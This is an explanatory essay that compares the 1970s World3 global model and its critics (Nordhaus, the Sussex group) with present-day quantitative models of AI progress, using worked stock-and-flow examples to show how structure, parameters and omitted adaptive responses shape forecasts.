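# Lessons of 1970s Global Modeling for Quantitative Models of AI Futures

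## How simulation models of the long-run future work

Global modeling uses computer simulation to study how population, industry, resources and the environment might develop together over decades. The best-known global model, World3, was built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Dennis Meadows. It supplied the charts for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book written for the Club of Rome, an informal international group concerned with long-range problems. The book argued that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years and end in collapse. Millions of people read the book and economists attacked it, and people still argue about what such a simulation can show.

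Since 2020, other researchers have built simulations of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), the speed at which AI might overtake human ability, and the economy that would follow. Some of this work has also reached policymakers, most visibly through *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario backed by its own forecasting model. The AI models share much of their mathematical structure with the 1970s models, and a small model of this kind can be worked out by hand.

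### A stock, two flows and a feedback loop

Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer whose method the World3 team used, called it system dynamics. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, compares its diagrams to the plan of an oil refinery, with vats, pipes and valves. A vat is a stock, meaning a quantity that accumulates, such as people, factories or unmined ore. Pipes carry flows into the stock and out of it, and valves set the rates. One line of arithmetic moves a stock forward by one period:

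new level = old level + length of period × (inflow − outflow)

Suppose a town has 100 machines. Each year the owners build new machines equal to 20 percent of the stock, and 10 percent of the stock wears out. The first year adds 20 and removes 10, which leaves 110. The second adds 22 and removes 11, which leaves 121. The more machines the town has, the more it builds the next year. Modelers call this a reinforcing feedback loop, and it produces exponential growth, meaning the stock grows by the same percentage in every period.

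We can add a second stock to the town, 500 tons of ore with no inflow. Each machine uses one ton a year, and the owners' building rate is proportional to the ore left, so it is 20 percent a year when the mine is full and 10 percent when it is half empty. At the start of the second year 400 tons remain, four fifths of the original, so the building rate is 16 percent. The owners add 17.6 machines, 11 wear out, and 116.6 are left.

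| End of year | Machines, no ore limit | Machines, 500 tons of ore | Ore left (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 400 |
| 2 | 121 | 116.6 | 290 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.5 | 173.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 114.8 | 54.9 |

The number of machines peaks in year 3 and then declines, with less than half a year's ore left at the end of year 4. This collapse results from two feedback loops, one that drives growth and one that restricts it late. No equation specifies the collapse directly.

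The 20 percent, the 10 percent and the 500 tons are parameters, the numbers a modeler feeds in. The structure is the set of equations, in which machines need ore, ore is never replenished, and building slows as the mine empties. A sensitivity analysis changes an input to see how much the output moves. Doubling the ore to 1,000 tons shifts the peak from year 3 to year 5 and raises it to about 131 machines, but no finite quantity of ore removes the peak, because the peak comes from the structure.

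Suppose instead that every year the town's engineers halve the ore each machine needs. The stock of machines no longer peaks. It reaches 124 after four years and settles into growth of about 1.4 percent a year. The engineers' work is an adaptive response, a change in prices, technology, behavior or policy that people make because of the trend being modeled. Halving every year is wildly optimistic, and a slower rate of saving only postpones the decline. Even so, the original equations could not have produced this result at any setting, because they left out adaptive responses.

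Hayes points out that the equations for stocks leave the modeler little freedom, because a stock has to balance like a set of accounts. A population, for example, changes only through births and deaths (and, in a regional model, migration). The equations that set the flow rates have no such constraint. His example is life expectancy, which in World3 depends on health services, food, pollution and crowding. If the modeler adds the four influences together, a fall in health services to zero only removes their contribution. If the modeler multiplies them, the same fall reduces life expectancy to zero. The World3 team multiplied them, then limited the result to between 20 and 80 years. Hayes considers neither rule simply right or wrong, and uses the example to show how many choices like this are hidden in a large model.

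A modeler who doubts the 500 tons can also run a Monte Carlo simulation. For each of thousands of runs, the computer draws a value at random from, say, 300 to 1,000 and does the same for the other parameters. The modeler then reports the spread of results. The spread is more informative than a single line on a chart, but it reflects only the uncertainty that the modeler expressed as ranges. Every run uses the same equations, so in the town without engineers every run ends in decline.

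### Scenarios, forecasts and the fit to the past

A scenario is a consistent account of one way events could go. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is. A conditional forecast falls between the two and is a claim about what would happen if certain assumptions held. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then the US Congress's advisory body on technology, reviewed five global modeling studies in *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982). It concluded that such models cannot produce precise predictions but can produce conditional forecasts and order-of-magnitude estimates.

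It is easier to say that a model shows tendencies, not predictions, than to keep to that distinction. Hayes notes that Forrester and the *Limits* team repeatedly described their graphs as showing only "dynamic tendencies", while the book made blunt statements about the next hundred years and its modelers offered policy advice. Presenting a set of scenarios avoids some of this problem. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, includes a future called Plateau in which a shortage of data limits AI by 2026. AI progress in 2026 went the other way, but the scenario was not a failed forecast, because CFG presented it alongside others and gave no single date as the expected one.

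Testing a model against history may not show which future to expect. A backcast runs a model backwards, or from a past date, to see whether it reproduces what happened. In the town above, both versions give exactly 110 machines after one year, so one year of records would fit both perfectly and could not distinguish endless growth from approaching decline. The same difficulty applies to real curves. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and flattens, as the case count in an epidemic does. But the early stretch of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, and knowing that a curve must flatten is not enough to predict when it will.

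A curve that fits past data well can still forecast badly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and extended it into the future. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, recounts that the curve reached infinity in 2026, a result the group evidently published tongue in cheek. The curve was hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the population grows, so the population becomes infinite at a finite date. In October 2026, one month before that date, TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion. People had begun to have fewer children as they grew richer, an adaptive response that the curve did not include.

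Extrapolation can also produce forecasts that are too low. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* endorses simple trend-fitting in many fields but finds it inadequate on its own for AI, because it anchors forecasters to what present systems can do and leads them to give too little weight to tasks that no current system can perform. This is part of the case for simulation. In *Limits to Simulated Growth* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht observes that statistical prediction mimics past rates and so forecasts a static world, whereas a simulation can trace a different one. The simulation can do this only through the modeler's assumptions, however, and Recht adds that if small changes can have unexpected consequences, so can a single poor modeling choice. The U.S. Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found in 1982 that modelers had no generally accepted tests of a model's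 realism.

### The quantities in AI models

In most AI models, computation plays the part that machines play in the town. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Multiplying the gains in each gives the gain in effective compute, so a developer who uses four times the computation with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

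Forecasters need some way to translate effective compute, an input, into AI ability. Many now use the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then found the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the AI completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI itself takes. Some forecasters use a stricter success rate of 80 percent. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses, the tasks come from software engineering, so extending the results to other human work requires a further assumption.

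The estimated growth rate of this measure has changed a lot. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. After an update to the task set in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, still tenfold a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Growing from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take a little over six doublings, or 22 months at the new rate and 43 at the old one.

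Many AI models also include a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The idea dates back at least to a 1964 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, which *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) discusses. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Whether one would follow depends on the strength of the loop, meaning how long each doubling of ability takes relative to the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fits within 60 months, which is von Foerster's kind of curve. If each doubling instead takes 25 percent longer than the last, growth continues but keeps slowing. Real systems would meet some ceiling, so the infinite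 growth in the first case is an artifact of the model.

A second number, the elasticity of substitution, matters almost as much. It measures how easily one input to research, such as labor, can replace another, such as the computers needed for experiments. When it is below one, the scarcer input eventually limits output. In a standard economic formula with equal weight on labor and computers, a millionfold increase in research labor with no extra computers raises output a thousandfold if the elasticity is one, but only doubles it if the elasticity is one half.

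Forecasters name several milestones along this path. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, says a company has an Automated Coder (AC) when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when AI can replace all its human researchers. "Takeoff" refers both to the transition from AI that automates much of AI research to AI far beyond human ability and to the speed of that transition. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

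METR's study of research inside the AI company Anthropic now provides evidence on the loop. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that more than half of the acceleration was probably due to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A modeler setting this parameter therefore has a wide range to work with and must take much of the evidence for it on trust.

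### Earlier comparisons with *The Limits to Growth*

Few writers have compared 1970s global modeling with AI forecasting. The most direct comparison is Recht (2026), *The Doom Franchise*, a post for his graduate seminar on forecasting. He places AI forecasters in a line of "computational millenarians" that starts with the population warnings of the 1970s. He argues that both groups extend an exponential and announce disaster, and that computers give both an illusion of objectivity. He finds one difference more troubling. AI companies are spending enormous sums to bring about the growth the forecasts describe, so he regards *AI 2027* and similar work as "design documents, not forecasts".

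Recht writes about authority and rhetoric, and he does not work through the equations on either side. His earlier post says the doom of *The Limits to Growth* did not play out, but it is too early to say that of World3, because Hayes describes its standard run as reaching collapse shortly before the middle of this century. Recht's remark about design documents is stronger, but a plan with a lot of money behind it can be a good guide to what will happen. In that case, the objection is about who gets to decide rather than whether the dates are right.

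Others compare people or attitudes. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* likens Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on AI risk, to Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*. Butterick's *The collapse of complex societies* instead treats both sets of warnings as serious. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) applies World3 to the resources that data centers consume, but does not compare it with the AI models. The economist William Nordhaus, who wrote a scathing review of Forrester's global model in 1973, later proposed indicators for an AI-driven "economic singularity", which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows. None of these works compares the structure and parameters of World3 with those of the AI models, as this reference does.

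### Five questions for each model

World3 contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, but a model's results may depend mainly on a few of its inputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting methods, notes that in one influential model of AI takeoff, the speed of automation, which is disputed, largely determines whether the transition is gradual or abrupt.

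Sensitivity analysis does not test the equations themselves, so it is also necessary to check which outcomes they guarantee. In the town example, the fixed stock of ore guaranteed a peak. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) similarly argues that World3's design makes every growth-based path, capitalist or socialist, end in collapse. An AI model's equations could likewise guarantee an explosion, or rule one out, whatever the data.

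A model can leave out adaptive responses like that of the engineers who saved ore. Leaving them out makes the town's future look too bleak, but omitting people's reactions does not always bias a result toward disaster. A model of AI that leaves out regulators, chip shortages or a company's decision to slow down could make progress look too fast.

A model's output can also look more precise than its inputs. The computer calculates that the town peaks at 118.4656 machines, but it starts from three round numbers that nobody measured. Hayes found no statistical analysis of the errors in World3's inputs. A date given to the month, or a smooth probability curve, can also hide imprecise inputs.

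The last question is *what the model persuaded people of*, which may differ from what its equations support. As Recht retells it, Forrester argued that policymakers always rely on models, mostly in their heads, and that a computer model at least lets people adjust its assumptions. Recht contrasts this with the historian Kevin Baker's argument that the ability to adjust a model itself wins trust, because people who can play out different worlds come to feel that the simulation is real. A single chart can also persuade people without giving them anything to adjust. In a 2025 letter quoted by Transformer, the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang called METR's time horizon benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

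## World3: how the 1972 model produced overshoot and collapse

### From World2 to World3

Jay Forrester was an engineer who worked on automatic control early in his career and moved to MIT's management school in 1956. There, Hayes recounts, he explained companies' cycles of hiring and layoffs as overshoot, in which managers reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales and went past the level they were aiming for. Similar delayed reactions produce the collapse in the global models.

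In 1970 the Club of Rome wanted a way to study population, poverty, pollution and other problems as one connected system. Forrester attended a meeting and sketched a world model on the flight home. According to OTA, he designed and documented a first version, World1, within three weeks, in time for presentations to the Club that July. He described a revised version, World2, in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*.

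The Club offered to sponsor further work, but Forrester preferred to continue on his own. His former student Dennis Meadows assembled a team, which received a $250,000 grant from the Volkswagen Foundation. The team built World3 in less than two years, using Forrester's method but adding detail. World2 held everyone on Earth in one stock, whereas World3, according to the software company Wolfram's documentation, separates children, young adults of childbearing age, older workers and the retired. The age groups matter because a population with many children keeps growing for decades after parents begin to have fewer.

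The team published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 but did not publish the full equations until 1974, in the technical volume *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*. OTA cites a critic who blamed pressure from the Club of Rome for the book coming out before the equations. Until 1974, readers had a flow diagram, 12 graphs of model runs and the team's explanations, but they could not rerun the model.

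### Five sectors and two growth loops

World3 simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 as a single unit, without countries, trade or migration. Its five sectors are population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. People have children who grow up and have children of their own, and industrial capital (factories and machines) produces more industrial capital. Deaths slow the first loop, and wear on factories and machines slows the second.

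The other sectors strengthen or restrain these loops. Industry supplies tractors and fertilizer to farms, and buildings and equipment to schools and hospitals. Industry and farming both release pollution, which can shorten lives and reduce harvests. Farmland expands when people clear new land and shrinks when soil erodes or cities grow. Industry also draws on a single nonrenewable stock that combines oil, iron and everything else people mine.

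World3 includes some adaptive responses. When food runs short, industry diverts capital to farming. As people grow richer, they want fewer children, after a delay of a generation or two.

Of the roughly 150 equations, 12 update the stocks and 21 set the flows between them. Hayes found most of the model's complexity in the rest, which are auxiliary equations that carry information from one part of the model to another. Many of these use tables of numbers, which account for part of the model's more than 400 inputs.

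One such table relates each person's resource use to industrial output per person. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) set the world average for 1970 at one unit of resources per person, when industrial output was about $230 per person. The average American, with about $1,600 of industrial output, used about seven units. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to both points, basing its shape on national figures for steel and copper, and assumed that other countries would follow the American path as they developed.

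The World3 team had much less data on pollution, and almost no global data existed on how it affects life expectancy. They tried several curves for this effect and found that the choice did not change the model's overall pattern. They settled on one in which pollution at ten times the 1970 level has almost no effect and pollution at a hundred times that level has a great effect. They thought leaving the effect out would be a worse error than guessing its size.

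The rule for combining several such effects is easier to overlook than any one curve. Hayes singled out World3's choice to multiply the four influences on life expectancy instead of adding them. Suppose that normal life expectancy is 60 years and that shortages cut the effects of food and health services to half their normal strength. Multiplying gives 60 × ½ × ½ = 15 years, which World3's lower limit would raise to 20. If each of the four influences instead contributed 15 years to a sum, the same shortages would leave life expectancy at 45 years. Food and services fall together in a collapse, so multiplying makes the death rate rise much more steeply than adding would.

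Hayes needed about a dozen steps to trace how service capital affects population. Those steps include a 20-year delay and a table that the program replaces with another in 1940. The replacement causes a sudden jump in the life expectancy curve.

### The standard run

In their standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy had worked since 1900. Up to 1970 the results generally follow the historical figures. Population rises from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion, output, food and services per person all grow, and about 95 percent of the original resources remain. The team assumed that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use, which they considered optimistic.

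A supply that would last 250 years at constant use runs out much sooner when use is growing. If use grows by a fraction *r* each year, a stock that would last *s* years at constant use lasts

ln(1 + *rs*) / *r* years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 4 percent growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years. The growth rate in World3 changes during the run, so this figure only illustrates the effect.

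Industry in the model declines before the resources are gone, because the remaining ones become more expensive to extract. Miners turn to poorer and deeper deposits, which take more machinery for each ton. EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, gives the equation for this step in simplified form:

industrial output = industrial capital × other factors × (1 − share of capital used to obtain resources)

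Some round numbers, which are not World3's own, show the consequence. Suppose $100 of capital produces $30 of output a year, owners reinvest a quarter of the output, and capital lasts 20 years, so $5 of it wears out each year. While resources are easy to obtain, owners invest $7.50 and the capital grows by 2.5 percent a year. If they have to use a third of the capital to obtain resources, output falls to $20 and investment to $5, just enough to replace what wears out. If they have to use half, investment falls to $3.75 and the capital shrinks. Mining continues, so the share of capital needed to obtain resources keeps rising.

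In the standard run, industry passes this turning point in the first half of the 21st century. Farms and hospitals have come to depend on industrial products such as fertilizer, pesticides and laboratory equipment, so they decline too. Population keeps rising for a while because many young people have yet to have children and families are slow to change their habits. It falls when shortages of food and health services push up the death rate.

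Population and industry go past their limits instead of leveling off below them because of delays. A baby takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and some cancer-causing pollutants take up to 20 years to produce symptoms. The team illustrated the effect with a separate simulation of the insecticide DDT, in which the world began reducing its use in 1970 and stopped completely in 2000. The amount in fish still rose for 11 years after the reductions began, and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. Growth makes such delays dangerous because the pressure keeps increasing until the response takes effect.

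Meadows and colleagues left the vertical scales off their graphs and called the exact timing of events meaningless, but they wrote that without a major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". They also said that any validity the model had ended at the point where growth stops. People would surely behave differently in a collapse, and the team had not tried to model how. They therefore claimed the least validity for the falling part of each curve, which gave the book its reputation for gloom.

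### Doubled resources and other technical solutions

The team knew its resource estimate could be wrong, so it ran the model again with twice the original stock. In the formula above, doubling a 250-year supply extends its life from 60 years to 76 when use grows at 4 percent. Correcting a much larger underestimate would also add only a few more decades.

Giving World3 more resources than in the standard run changes the cause of the collapse. Industry grows larger and releases enough pollution to saturate the natural processes that break it down. Pollution then rises very rapidly, harvests fall and the death rate jumps. Resources still end up severely depleted.

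Meadows and colleagues then removed the limits one after another, introducing most of the changes in 1975.

| Run | Assumptions added | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Twice the stock of resources in 1900 | Pollution |
| "Unlimited" resources | Doubled stock, and recycling that cuts resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
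| Pollution control | As above, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, once farmland runs out |
| Higher yields | As above, with harvests per hectare doubled | Pollution |
| Birth control | Pollution control run, with couples having only the children they want | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| All of these together | Every change listed above | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution, before 2100 |

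*The Limits to Growth* makes very generous assumptions about technology and admits that several are unrealistic. The runs still end in decline because each technology raises a limit by a fixed multiple, while population and industry keep growing exponentially. For example, if pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, total pollution returns to its original level once output has doubled twice. World industrial output was growing by about 7 percent a year in the mid-1960s, doubling every ten years, so at that pace the improvement would last two decades.

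Meadows and colleagues represented each technology separately because they saw no way to combine pills, seeds and oil rigs in a single variable. They also chose the date and size of each improvement themselves. World3 has no equation for engineers responding to a new shortage by improving the technology again, as they did every year in the town example. Critics soon made this one of their main targets.

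### The stabilized runs

To avoid collapse, the team constrained the growth loops themselves, first by setting births equal to deaths from 1975 onward. Industry grew even faster than before, then collapsed as resources ran out. The team next also held industrial capital constant from 1985 by setting investment equal to depreciation. Population and living standards stabilized at a fairly high level until resource shortages reduced output.

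The run that reaches a lasting equilibrium needs more changes. Capital stops growing in 1990. Each unit of industrial output uses a quarter as many resources and releases a quarter as much pollution. People spend more on services and less on manufactured goods. Society invests in food production even where it is unprofitable, protects the soil, and builds machines that last longer. World population then settles slightly above its early 1970s level, with more than twice as much food per person and a life expectancy of nearly 70. Average income is about $1,800, which is three times the world average in the early 1970s and half the US average.

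The team also tried a less rigid version, in which families want two children on average and have perfect birth control, and industrial output per person stays near its 1975 level. OTA reports a resulting population of about 6 billion in 2050. When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, the equilibrium failed, with shortages of food and resources before 2100. During the 25 years of delay, the simulated economy used about as many resources as the stabilized one used in 125 years.

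These runs show that World3 does not collapse under every policy. But OTA notes that the team found them by working backward from the outcome it wanted. Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that calling one outcome better than another reflected their own values, and they described the rule that births equal deaths as an experimental device, not necessarily a recommendation.

Wil Thissen, who studied World3 as part of a Dutch project on global modeling, tested the team's recommended package of policies on the model. *Investigations into the World3 Model* (Thissen, 1978) showed that a much simpler and less far-reaching policy could also make the model significantly more stable. He found that the population World3 could sustain was much lower than the team's assumptions about each separate limit suggested, mainly because pollution reduces food production.

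### How much depended on the numbers

Meadows and colleagues defended their use of rough data by arguing that the model's structure mattered more. They wrote that different numbers might change the speed of growth or the date of a collapse, but that even rather large changes would not generally alter the basic pattern. Other researchers could test this claim once they had the equations.

Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, changed each World3 parameter by a small percentage, measured how much the main outputs moved, and then changed the parameters with the largest effects together. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, quote the 1976 paper's main result, that changing three parameters by 10 percent each in 1975 averted the collapse of world population. The altered and standard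 runs were identical until 1975, so no comparison with earlier historical data could have distinguished them.

The three parameters are the amount of capital needed to produce a unit of output, the average lifetime of capital, and the share of industrial output that people consume. All three belong to the loop that drives industry. The example of $100 of capital shows why small changes to them have such large effects. Suppose people consume half of the output, farming and services take a quarter, and owners reinvest the remaining quarter. In the table, each parameter changes by 10 percent, first in the direction that slows industry and then in the direction that speeds it up.

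| | Slower industry | Unchanged | Faster industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed per $1 of output | $3.67 | $3.33 | $3.00 |
| Yearly output | $27.27 | $30.00 | $33.33 |
| Share of output consumed | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Share reinvested | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Investment | $5.45 | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| Lifetime of capital | 18 years | 20 years | 22 years |
| Yearly wear | $5.56 | $5.00 | $4.55 |
| Growth of capital | −0.1% | 2.5% | 5.5% |

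Industrial capital grows by the small difference between investment and wear, so modest changes to both can stop its growth or more than double it. Vermeulen and De Jongh tried combinations of changes in both directions, and the one that slows industry presumably averted the collapse. The most sensitive parameters they listed also included normal life expectancy, desired family size, the length of the reproductive years and three measures of land productivity.

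If the three parameters are estimates, this result is damaging, because nobody in 1972 knew the average lifetime of the world's machines to within 10 percent. If people can change them, the result partly supports the book's advice. In its stabilized runs, the team similarly shifted industrial output from investment to consumption, although it made capital last longer, not shorter. Even then, much smaller changes than the book recommended would have been enough.

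Austin and Cottler used the same method in 1977 to look for sensitive parameters, then discussed which of them people might change in the real world. Heath and colleagues quote their view that a model's output is of "little practical interest" if small variations in the inputs change the results. Austin and Cottler may have tested Forrester's World2 instead of World3. Cottler's 1974 dissertation, *System analysis techniques applied to the Forrester World Model*, has the same main title as their article and names Forrester's model.

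World3 has more than 400 numbers, but a few assumptions about capital and resources largely determine the shape of its standard run. Thissen (1976), in *Investigations into the World3 Model*, argued that growth followed by decline results from only these few assumptions. His later analysis of the whole model confirmed that the capital and resources sector drives the rise and fall of all the others.

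Heath and colleagues instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the standard run. They rewrote World3 in a modern programming language, checked that it reproduced the published graphs, and ran it a million times. Where they could, they took the spread of each input from the data in the 1974 technical volume. Where the data were too sparse, they chose a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percent of the normal value for parameters based on intuition or a single source, and 5 to 10 percent for those with three or more sources. They describe these choices as essentially arbitrary.

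The results varied widely in size. The standard deviation of population across runs reached about 1.5 billion people, roughly a fifth of the standard run's peak of about 7 billion. Heath and colleagues report it as 0.43 because they divide it by the 1970 population. By 2030 the middle 90 percent of runs spanned 3.76 billion people. The standard deviation reached 0.54 times the 1970 level for industrial output per person and 3.6 times the 1970 level for pollution.

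The shape of the curves varied much less. More than 95 percent of the runs produced curves that rose, peaked and fell in nearly the same way as the standard run. Of 100 sampled population curves that the researchers plotted, two rose slowly until 2100 without a collapse. Heath and colleagues conclude that the exact numbers may be of little practical use but the pattern is still of interest. They add that such an analysis could have helped the original team explain its model to critics.

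This does not contradict Vermeulen and De Jongh's finding. They chose three sensitive parameters and moved each in the direction that mattered, whereas Heath and colleagues drew every input independently. If each of the three had a standard deviation of 10 percent, the chance that random draws would move them all at least 10 percent in the required direction would be about 1 in 250. A Monte Carlo simulation therefore gives that combination very little weight. This is reasonable if the parameters are uncertain facts about the world, but not if governments and companies can deliberately change several of them at once. Heath and colleagues also kept the parameters fixed throughout each run, and suggest that future work introduce stabilizing policies at a randomly chosen date.

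World3's numerical results seem to have been fragile, but its pattern of overshoot and collapse was fairly stable as long as the equations stayed the same and nobody deliberately changed the growth loop. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) fitted the parameters of a 2005 version of the model to more recent data and still obtained overshoot and collapse. But all these runs share World3's equations, and Heath and colleagues note that the model has no separate sector for renewable resources, an omission that alone makes a collapse nearly certain.

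## What World3 left out: the critiques by Nordhaus and the Sussex group

The economists and policy researchers who attacked the MIT models in 1972 and 1973 made two complaints. The first was that the modelers had few measurements to support their equations. The second was that the equations took too little account of how people had for generations invented things, replaced scarce materials and had smaller families as they grew richer. Better data could have answered the first complaint, but answering the second would have required adding terms to the equations.

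### "Measurement without data"

The best-known critique came from William Nordhaus, then a young economist at Yale. *World dynamics: Measurement without data* (Nordhaus, 1973) criticized Forrester's World2, since most readers could not yet obtain the equations of World3. Nordhaus counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships in World2 and wrote, "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies." In his view, running such a model on a computer only made guesses look precise.

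Sam Cole, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, reached nearly the same conclusion. According to eoinaldo's *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, Cole could find only two real data points in World2, the world population in 1900 and in 1970. World3 had three times as many equations, but Cole thought the data behind them were no better.

The chemist Ugo Bardi defends Forrester in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018). He argues that both MIT groups calibrated their models to historical figures and left those figures off their graphs for clarity. He also points out that Newton thought of a plausible law of gravitation before adjusting its constant to fit the planets. The comparison helps Forrester less than Bardi suggests, because astronomers could check Newton's law against planets not used to set the constant, while two population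 figures cannot test 22 curves.

In *Lethal Model 2*, his 1992 review of the MIT team's updated book, Nordhaus acknowledged that the team seemed to have calibrated some of its equations, including the one for population. Bardi takes this as a retreat, but Nordhaus had made his original charge against World2. The charge was nearly true of World2 but would have been too sweeping for World3, because the MIT team had at least used national steel and copper figures to estimate resource use in that model.

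Part of the dispute was about method. Myrtveit (2005), in *The World Model Controversy*, describes the two sides as coming from different scientific traditions. Economists trained in econometrics estimate each equation from data, while system dynamics practitioners write down what they believe causes what, then judge the model by its overall behavior.

### The reply about the birth-rate chart

The strongest reply to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974) concerns a single chart. Nordhaus had plotted birth rates against income for several countries and added a curve, labeled as Forrester's assumption, that fit the data badly. But he had drawn the curve from one relationship in World2, holding crowding, pollution and food per person constant. When the model runs, all of these change together.

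Suppose that in some model a doubling of income alone raises population growth from 1 percent a year to 1.5 percent, while the crowding and pollution that come with the doubling lower it by 0.8 percentage points. The historical record would then show growth falling to 0.7 percent as people grew richer. A researcher who compared the income effect alone with that record would wrongly reject the model.

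Forrester and colleagues ran the full World2 model, and its birth rates changed with income in broadly the way the data did. Bardi reports that Myrtveit later re-examined the question and agreed with them. Nordhaus was therefore mistaken about the chart.

However, the match with the data does not show why population growth slows. In the invented example, it slows because the world becomes crowded and dirty, so more economic growth makes life worse. If people instead choose smaller families because they are richer, more economic growth relieves the pressure. Both explanations could fit the same records, but they lead to opposite futures.

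In an interview in Oltmans (1974), *On Growth*, Nordhaus said that almost every empirical study had found population growth declining with affluence. When he altered a simplified version of World2 so that population stayed level or fell slightly, the model produced greater affluence than the world had ever seen. A critic quoted by Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, reported that fertility had begun to fall in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. Hecox adds that population would still grow much larger before such a slowdown took effect. Nordhaus thought, with some hesitation, that his objection also applied to World3. He was at least partly wrong, because families in World3 want fewer children as they grow richer.

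Forrester's defense, that critics must judge the equations together, does not answer every charge. Nordhaus wrote that in World2, doubling both blast furnaces and ore fields would quadruple pig iron output. Bardi objects that Nordhaus never showed the full model doing this and that the other equations would correct it. The other equations affect how many furnaces and ore fields the simulated world has, but not how much the production equation gives for a stated number of each. If Nordhaus read that equation correctly, it was faulty regardless of the others.

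The reply reached few economists. It appeared in *Policy Sciences*, a much less prominent journal than the *Economic Journal*, which had printed the attack. Bardi thinks the *Economic Journal* probably rejected it, although he has no record that Forrester submitted it there.

### Steady progress in the Sussex runs

The Sussex critics worked at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit. Dennis and Donella Meadows visited them in July 1972 and gave them technical reports, which let them examine World3 before the public could. Thirteen researchers then wrote a book of criticism, *Thinking about the Future* (1973), which an American publisher reissued as *Models of Doom*.

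The Sussex group accepted that population and industry cannot grow exponentially forever on a finite planet, but disagreed with MIT about technology. Christopher Freeman's introduction to the group's book put technical change "at the heart of our differences" (quoted in MacNeil 2025, *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, a history critical of the group). Cole and his colleague Robert Curnow found it "particularly suspect" that the models lacked adaptive economic, technological and social feedback.

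The MIT team had tested the effect of better technology by changing a number once, on a date it chose. The Sussex group instead let the discovery of resources, recycling and pollution control improve steadily. Freeman reported that including technical progress throughout the model had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes" that the model otherwise produced.

We can see why with a small calculation, using illustrative rates. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year and pollution starts at 1.

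| Pollution per unit of output | Total pollution after 50 years | Total pollution after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never improves | 4.4 | 19.2 |
| Falls once, to a quarter | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Falls by 2 percent every year | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Falls by 3 percent every year | 0.96 | 0.91 |

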